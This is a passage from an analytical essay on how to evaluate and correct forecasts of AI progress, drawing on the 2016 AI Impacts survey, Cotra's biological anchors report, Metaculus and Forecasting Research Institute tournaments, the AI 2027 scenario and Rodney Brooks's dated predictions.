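| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Ho and colleagues measured a gain of 0.55 a year at the frontier. Every row has to come close to that figure, because the calculation attributes to algorithms whatever progress compute doesn't explain. A forecaster could therefore use 4x or 20x and make almost the same prediction, as long as compute kept growing at its old rate.

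The choice of figures matters once compute growth changes. Ten years with constant compute would bring a gain of 2.6 on the LLaMA 2 figures and 4.0 on the LLaMA 3.1 figures, a difference larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Past progress alone can't show which figures are right, so forecasts built from these drivers are uncertain too.

### What the 2016 respondents believed

In 2016 AI Impacts asked some respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed if one driver had grown more slowly over the previous decade. Each person answered for three of the five drivers, chosen at random.

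| Imagined change | Median reduction in progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The median respondent expected diminishing returns from research effort. If halving the number of researchers cuts progress by 30%, and the same relationship holds for increases, doubling the number would raise progress by only about 43%.

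The answers on hardware and algorithms are inconsistent if the two made separate contributions that added up. In that case, halving progress in algorithms would halve overall progress only if algorithms had produced all of it. The answers on hardware imply the same about hardware, since a 5-fold fall in its cost is about half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. The answers are compatible if better algorithms and cheaper hardware are of little use without each other, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found for the largest improvements. A simpler possible explanation is that people tend to answer 50% when a question describes about half as much of something.

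In later estimates, too, both compute and algorithms matter. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that growth in compute had contributed more to progress in language models than better algorithms had. According to figures Gundlach and colleagues take from that work, compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four, a split of about 60 to 40 on a logarithmic scale.

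That comparison is loose because the respondents were judging AI in general, instead of language models, over the decade before 2016. The question was also about the price of hardware, but most of the growth in compute came from developers buying more hardware or using it for longer. None of the five questions was about how the amount of training compute affects progress. The question on funding comes closest, but funding also pays for researchers and data.

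### Measuring progress itself

Researchers have to measure AI capability before they can work out what drives its progress, but a benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of capability. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, so it can no longer separate the best models by much. Ho and colleagues point out that it would also fail to separate the original GPT from GPT-2, which is far more capable, because both would score 0%.

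If a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a flawless system scores about 90%, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the remaining questions are difficult or faulty. Some benchmarks have high error rates, according to Ho and colleagues, who cite reviews of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. Scores also depend on how testers phrase the request, what software they put around the model and how long they let it work.

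Combining many benchmarks gets round the limited range of each one. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of the 2025 paper, which gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores. The 2025 paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations, so the formula has to bridge large gaps.

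An index that combines benchmarks into a single number depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they are divided. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test of identifying places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. An index with more programming benchmarks would therefore rank Claude higher even if the models stayed the same.

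METR's time horizons use a unit that is easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Mythos preview's horizon of about three hours is for an 80% success rate, and it would be longer at 50%.

Converting capability into a time horizon adds another assumption about how the two are related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, which matched past models well. They used it to project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But when they predicted time horizons from SWE-bench Verified alone, the predictions were less accurate than using the average horizon for every model.

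These uncertainties make it hard even to tell whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, and METR's time horizons suggest a similar change. But when Ho and colleagues ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time.

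## Finding out why a forecast missed

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Dan had forecast threefold growth in compute and fourfold growth in efficiency. He was wrong about both, but his errors cancelled out and his total was exactly right. Eve had forecast fourfold growth in compute but only 1.5-fold growth in efficiency, so her total was half the true figure. She was wrong only about efficiency, and could fix her forecast by changing that one number if she knew it was the source of the error.

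An evaluator can check which of a forecast's inputs were wrong only if the forecaster wrote them down. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave dates and probabilities without saying how fast they expected compute or algorithms to improve. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published her inputs, so her forecast is a good one to check this way.

### The biological anchors forecast

According to Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her answer was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that it might well contain errors and asked readers not to spread its charts without the explanation.

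She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she based several guesses on biology and called them anchors. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in whether the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. Another started from all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

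She then forecast three trends: how much developers would spend on a training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how much better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute required with 2020 algorithms,

where algorithmic efficiency is 1 in 2020. Her central date was around 2050. That is a thirty-year forecast, but it depends on yearly growth rates that people can already compare with what happened.

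### Which input was wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) makes that comparison, using Epoch AI's figures for the actual growth rates. It also covers a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Alexander finds that both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing, but that they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

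Because the inputs multiply, their errors add up once converted to logarithms:

log(actual total / forecast total) = log(actual compute / forecast compute) + log(actual efficiency / forecast efficiency).

Alexander puts expected growth in effective compute at 3.6x a year. Dividing by 1.3 to remove the growth from better algorithms leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. The table adds up the errors over five years, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

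| Input | Forecast per year | Actual per year | Actual ÷ forecast after five years | Orders of magnitude | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 3.7 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | 65 | 1.82 | 76% |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.8x | 243 | 2.39 | 100% |

Alexander's total of 10.7x differs only because of rounding. At the forecast rate of 1.3x a year, algorithms would have become about 3.7 times as efficient in five years. They actually improved 3x a year and became 243 times as efficient, 65 times the forecast. Some of the smaller error in physical compute comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra left out. Developers used their chips for longer on each run, so compute grew faster than spending and prices alone would imply.

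An error of that size matters a great deal to the date. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the goal at about 12 orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would cover it in about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold in about 12. (Cotra's own date was later than this because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.)

Nobody has yet observed an error in Cotra's date, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so he is comparing one forecast with others. Some of the growth figures he treats as actual also draw on companies' plans for the next few years. The evidence that Cotra underestimated growth in effective compute is much firmer than the evidence that her date is twenty years late.

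### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The most efficient of the later models needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Across the six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

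She then chose a slower rate of improvement, 30% a year. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every 32 months, twice as long as in her main source. She argued that researchers can aim directly at improving the score on a narrow benchmark, but couldn't do that for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

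If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her forecast would still have been about 18 times too low after five years. Her adjustment lowered it by a further factor of 3.6, making the total error 65-fold. On a log scale, about 70% of the error in algorithms came from the published measurement and 30% from her own judgement.

Alexander thinks the measurement was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while much more remained to be gained at the frontier. That is plausible, but a later estimate, also for image recognition, gave a halving time of 9 months instead of 16, so at least part of the gap may come from how researchers measure efficiency rather than how hard the task is.

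### The same forecast with other measures

The 200% figure is also an estimate, and replacing it changes the share of the error attributed to algorithms. The next table keeps the same physical compute figures but uses five different estimates of actual algorithmic progress.

| Actual efficiency gain per year | Source | Error in algorithms after five years | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|
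| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown | 3.6-fold | 50% |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | 11-fold | 65% |
| 3x | Epoch AI, as used by Alexander | 65-fold | 76% |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2,100-fold | 85% |
| 16x | Scher | 280,000-fold | 91% |

If the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress is right, Cotra was as wrong about physical compute as about algorithms, and an evaluator would tell the next forecaster to work equally hard on both. If the highest is right, the error about physical compute hardly matters. The highest estimate is the least suitable for explaining the miss, because it is a catch-up rate. It could also understate that rate, since *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* leaves out proprietary models whose training compute nobody can estimate well.

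The shares of the error also depend on what the evaluator thinks the original forecast was. *Takeoff speeds update*, a recalculation of Davidson's model that is apparently Alexander's source, gives different totals of 2.5x a year for the forecast and 12x for actual growth. In Davidson's model, research inputs grew by about 19% a year and each doubling of them produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithms improved by about 1.24x a year. That leaves 2x of the forecast growth for physical compute, which actually grew about 4x. Algorithms then account for only about 56% of the error, although their actual rate of progress is still 3x.

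Even perfect measurements might not show how much of a missed forecast was due to spending and how much to algorithms. If the most important algorithmic improvements work better in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, extra compute raises measured algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who underestimated only spending would then appear to have underestimated algorithmic progress as well.

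### A second input that may have been wrong

Alexander reports that putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model moves the model's date to 2030, and argues that correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current opinion. But *Takeoff speeds update* describes changing both the growth rates and the compute required for AI that can do every job in the economy, which falls from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. The table shows the date the model gives for each combination of these changes.

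| | Original compute requirement | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

(The figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios, including some in which growth slows.)

How much of a miss each error explains can depend on the order in which the evaluator corrects them. Correcting the growth rates first moves the forecast date about five years earlier, and then lowering the requirement moves it another six. If the requirement is lowered first, it accounts for eight years and the growth rates for just over three. Neither order is more correct. Faster growth saves more years when the requirement is higher, so correcting the growth rates has a larger effect if the evaluator hasn't yet lowered the requirement. Taking logarithms avoids this problem when errors multiply, but it doesn't help with dates.

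The lower requirement is also the less well supported of the two corrections, because it rests on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research work. *Takeoff speeds update* says that this estimate is hard to ground in evidence. Part of the correction is therefore itself an opinion about current systems, which makes the corrected model's agreement with current opinion less impressive than it looks.

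Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement had another weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in a comment that Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*. To compare algorithms with the brain, she looked at how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts. Dialysis machines, for example, are less efficient than kidneys, but solar panels are more efficient than leaves. She concluded that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. But most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

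If so, it is unclear from which year to start counting algorithmic progress, and the choice matters far more at a growth rate of 3x a year than at 1.3x. Moving the start by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of 190 at 1.3x a year. At 3x, it changes it by a factor of about 3.5 billion, or 9.5 of the 12 orders of magnitude that Alexander says AI had to cross. An evaluator who corrects only the growth rate is assuming that the estimate described 2020.

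The anchors also contain errors that cancel out. AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and this hasn't transformed the world, so Cotra's lowest brain-based requirement was too low. Alexander thinks the version for tasks lasting years is probably too high, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. These two anchors balance so closely that using only an anchor for tasks of hours to days would barely change her date. Averaging several doubtful guesses is a sensible way to make errors cancel, but Alexander can't tell whether it worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

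### When errors cancel across questions

Errors can also cancel out across a set of questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, most of whom are not AI specialists. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

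For each question, he checked where the true value fell within the forecasters' predicted range. If the forecasters were unbiased, as many true values should fall in the top tenth of the range as in any other tenth. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but the result changed when he separated the questions by subject.

| Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too little progress forecast |
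| Computing hardware | Too much |
| Number of research papers | Too much |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected while hardware improved more slowly, but this doesn't show that they, like Cotra, underestimated algorithms, because the hardware questions didn't measure the compute used to train AI. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Most of these run scientific simulations, and a few of the best have no graphics chips. Other questions were about how much performance a dollar would buy, but developers could have trained larger models despite disappointing prices by spending far more than forecasters expected.

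Prieto gives several other reasons for caution. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The largest misses on hardware came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, which he attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Leaving that period out would probably make the hardware forecasts look less optimistic. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after. Asked by a Metaculus researcher how much of the pattern was real, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, and less sure about the other subjects, which had fewer questions.

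The tournament forecasts were not very accurate either. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus. In a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, a mixture of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77 on the numerical ones. The specialists may have helped, but the questions may also have been easier. Prieto found no bias in those 34 questions, which were too few to separate by subject.

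Other analyses of Metaculus forecasts found different results. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) looked at 41 questions asking whether some development would happen by a given date. Based on the typical forecaster's probabilities, 17.5 developments were expected, but 11 happened. If the forecasts had been unbiased and the outcomes independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%. Dillon calls this only weak evidence of optimism, because the outcomes were probably related. The questions were also very short-range, with a median of 77 days.

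The Brier score didn't reveal the problem. Forecasters scored 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if they had been perfectly calibrated. Errors also cancelled out across Dillon's 16 numerical questions. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, but only two of the true values fell in the middle half of the predicted range, when about eight should have. Forecasters were far too confident, but they didn't lean towards predicting faster or slower progress.

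Dillon looked into why some developments had not happened. On one question, it seems that nobody had tried. On another, a system had met the technical conditions, but the question also required its developers to submit it to a journal, and they had not. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast compute and algorithms would improve could still have got both questions wrong, so errors like these shouldn't count against anyone's estimate of how fast they improve.

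Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, studied 22 questions on the same four subjects as the tournament and found decent accuracy and calibration. Metaculus (2023) covered more questions than any of the others, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical questions. Its community had a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, better than the 0.25 baseline. Metaculus was grading its own forecasts, and it didn't test whether the errors leaned towards optimism.

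Dillon's and Prieto's findings may be compatible. Dillon found too much optimism about whether particular developments would happen within months, while Prieto found too much caution about how high benchmark scores would rise, often over longer periods. The four analyses overlap, so they are not independent tests, and none covers ten-year forecasts.

### What an evaluator can still claim

Uncertainty about a driver affects some conclusions much more than others. In Alexander's figures, physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective* compute to grow, so any improvement in algorithms makes their forecast too low. If algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate from recent experiments, effective compute after five years would be about ten times what they expected. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, it would be nearly 8,000 times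 what they expected.

An evaluator can say with some confidence that the forecast of effective compute was too cautious. It is harder to say how much of the error came from algorithms, as estimates range from about half to about nine-tenths. No one can determine whether the compute requirement was also wrong until someone builds a system that meets Cotra's definition, and even then people may disagree about how much effective compute it took.

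The direction of the error is clear only because outsiders can estimate physical compute reasonably well. In the 2016 survey, the count of successes could be anywhere from 12 to 30, so even the direction of the error is uncertain, and it is too early to look for its cause.

A forecaster can get the direction right without understanding the cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised Cotra's report and expected an earlier date, partly because he thought researchers would find a fundamentally new method if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s. Alexander judges that no such method has appeared and that existing ones have instead improved faster than Cotra expected. He still gives Yudkowsky credit, because Yudkowsky had argued that one or the other would happen. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the forecast depended on computing prices continuing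 to fall, which proved not to be the problem. He came closer to the cause when he added, almost in passing, that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper.

Hobbhahn criticised the report for treating algorithmic efficiency as a fixed number. Using a range instead might have exposed the weakness in advance. With 12 orders of magnitude to cross and physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year, the wait would be 23 years if algorithms improved by 1.2x a year and 13 years if they improved by 3x. Cotra had spent the least time on this input, so a ten-year difference would have been a good reason to study it further. A range would also have given more weight to early dates. The published model put less than a 10% chance on transformative AI arriving as soon as the typical forecaster now expects.

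## Correcting a ten-year forecast that is still open

Nobody can score a forecast for 2033 yet, but people who have to plan around one can adjust it for the errors in forecasts whose dates have passed. The 2016 survey is the only large source of errors in ten-year AI forecasts, and more than half of the verdicts on its forecasts are disputed. Forecasts over one to three years have clearer outcomes, so they are a sensible place to start, though their errors may be a poor guide to errors in longer forecasts.

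### Four results that few people expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results.

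| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Unbiased forecasters would average about 50%, because half of all outcomes should fall above the middle of their forecast range. Both groups were well below that, so they expected too little progress. But all four tests depend on reasoning about text, so one unexpectedly good generation of language models could beat the forecasts on all of them.

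The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI, but this may not be because the experts knew more. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

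Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't show that the formula would have beaten them on the AI questions alone.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

People who expected rapid progress did better at forecasting benchmark results. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress to the end of that year, and 421 replied. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, more than a decade before the median date in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Most of those who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

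| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
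| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to the danger of AI hacking. They were wrong about what companies would disclose, and this lowered a forecast that was meant to be about capability.

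The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Those probabilities add up to 1.55 expected increases, and OpenAI raised all three levels. These outcomes depend on how the company applies its own rules as well as on what its models can do. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended, so nobody could score that question.

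The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expected even faster progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and then build superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities in the scenario moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025.

That figure is an average of categories, and the individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a pace of 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which the group thought gave too much weight to one driver.

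The scenario scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because AI Futures Project's starting estimate was too high. The group told a reader that it made that estimate before METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group's estimate for late 2025 is therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, even though it believes there was significant progress in between.

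By October 2026 Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. He also points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 100%, so the shortfall doesn't show that their median forecasts were too optimistic.

### A sceptic's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, because he thought other people were promising too much. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic".

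In most of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen *no earlier than* a given year. Such a prediction can fail only by being too pessimistic. For example, he said that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. If it arrives in 2060, the prediction will still count as correct, even if he had privately expected it in 2029. His success rate is therefore little evidence of whether he leans towards optimism.

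The events for which he also gave a latest date provide better evidence. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business has paused its flights for two years, and the other planned only test flights for late 2026. He also expected a major city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and now thinks that date is at serious risk of being missed.

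Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives early verdicts on seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028, which leaves 19 open. One was that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, so it would need to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Brooks originally meant taxis that needed no human help at all. He now accepts services whose staff can intervene remotely, which makes his prediction more likely to fail. In other cases, he claims credit when people have achieved something by different means from those everyone had in mind, which favours him and which another judge might dispute.

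He also has a reason to stress how hard robotics is, since he runs a company that makes warehouse robots and regards humanoid robots as largely for show. Still, his record covers eight years, a much longer period than the 2025 surveys cover, and mainly concerns machines that have to work in the physical world.

### Do people overestimate practical effects?

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. If most forecasters fall between the two, their forecasts of benchmark scores should be too low and their forecasts of practical effects too high.

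In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contests. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives a later figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but with so few problems, two or three more correct answers greatly change the size of the error.

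The table sorts the recent forecasts by what they were about.

| Subject | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The four results in the 2022 tournament; Cybench; OSWorld; LiveCodeBench Pro | RE-Bench; FrontierMath for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, twice |
| Sales and use of AI software | Revenue in 2025 and 2026; share of work done with AI | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* | |
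| Wider effects | | GDP and employment | Public concern; OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027* |
| Physical technology | | | Brooks's latest dates; hydrogen; carbon capture |

Forecasters underestimated revenue, which is a practical effect, by more than they underestimated most benchmarks. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panel members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Both results contradict the idea that people overestimate practical effects in general.

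Forecasts have more often been too high for things that require building equipment or changing public opinion. This division fits the table better, but it has exceptions. For example, few respondents to the 2016 survey expected a robot to outrun the fastest people within ten years, but a robot has done so. Brooks also chose many of his events because other people were promising them, so they may be unusually prone to delay.

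The direction of the error also depends on who makes the forecast. AI Digest's respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were right. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted a lower score, 32%, for the end of 2026. A correction based on past errors should therefore use errors that similar forecasters made on similar tasks.

### From one year to ten

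Small errors in a growth rate are hard to see over one year. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to triple every year, but it grows 3.5-fold each year. After one year the quantity is 17% above the forecast, and most people would call the forecast accurate. After ten years it is 4.7 times the forecast.

Other short-term errors fade. Graphics chip prices rose around 2021, which spoiled forecasts for a year or two but would matter little to a forecast for 2030. A forecaster who is far off in one year may therefore still have a sound view of the decade.

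The 2016 survey offers one direct comparison between an early check and a ten-year check. Its fixed-probabilities forecasts looked accurate after 5.5 years, but by ten years they were far too optimistic on the strict count and far too cautious on the generous one. On either count, the good result in 2023 was a poor guide to the error in 2026.

Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term views to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the scored questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 was close to zero. Similarly, AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will outdo people at everything, because they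 interpret the scores differently.

None of this tests whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over ten. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy over three and eight years. Until then, short forecasts are most useful for checking whether a forecaster had the right starting point and current rate of growth. Ten-year forecasts are still better evidence for estimating the error at ten years, even though their verdicts are disputed.

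### The correction, step by step

1. Restate the forecast in both forms, as a probability for the final date and as the year in which the probability reaches 50%.
2. Find past forecasts of the same kind of task over a similar period, and compare the number of successes with the expected count.
3. Shift the forecast to allow for that error.
4. Widen the result, because a few past tasks are weak evidence.
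5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and report how much the answer changes.

The AI Futures Project has already applied a version of this correction to its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It found that events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace and stretched the remaining timeline to match. The scenario had AI advancing from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, and the adjusted period runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and accounting for this shifts the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

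Two tasks from AI Impacts' 2023 survey show how the procedure works on single forecasts. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list by about 2030, and of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040. Those waits are about 7 and 17 years. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of success within *t* years is

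1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the wait until the 50% date. By autumn 2033, ten years after the survey, the chance is 63% for the novel and 34% for the wiring.

The survey's dates combine both wordings, so the comparison uses the average of the two in the 2016 survey. On that basis, respondents expected 5.4 successes among the 12 language and speech tasks, and the strict count is 6. They expected about 1.65 successes among the three robotics tasks, and the strict count is 1.

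Adding or subtracting percentage points can push a probability past 0% or 100%, so the shift uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds in the outcomes ÷ odds in the past forecasts).

A group of three tasks could still produce an extreme correction, so the calculation adds to each group two imaginary tasks that turned out exactly as forecast. For robotics, the forecast was 1.65 successes out of 3, which is 55%, or odds of 1.22. The imaginary tasks add 1.1 successes and 0.9 failures to the actual one success and two failures. The totals are 2.1 successes and 2.9 failures, or odds of 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by 1.22 gives a correction factor of 0.59. Multiplying the original odds for the wiring, 0.50, by this factor gives corrected odds of 0.30, or a 23% chance.

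The table repeats this for two comparison groups per task, with the new 50% date in brackets. The novel-writing task was also in the 2016 survey, and its generous figures count every other disputed task as done. If machines can already write such a novel, the forecast is no longer open and needs no correction.

| Task | Uncorrected | Compared with | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
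| Novel | 63% (2030) | 12 language and speech tasks | 67% (2030) | 92% (2026) |
| Novel | 63% (2030) | The novel and two song tasks | 34% (2040) | 80% (2028) |
| Wiring | 34% (2040) | 3 robotics tasks | 23% (2050) | 40% (2037) |
| Wiring | 34% (2040) | All 32 tasks | 24% (2048) | 84% (2027) |

The correction to the novel-writing forecast can reverse depending on which group of tasks it is based on. Machines did slightly better than forecast on language tasks as a whole, even on the strict count, mainly because they learned to answer questions. But they have not clearly succeeded at any of the three creative tasks. Writing a novel belongs to both groups, and nobody has a rule for choosing which group's past errors to apply.

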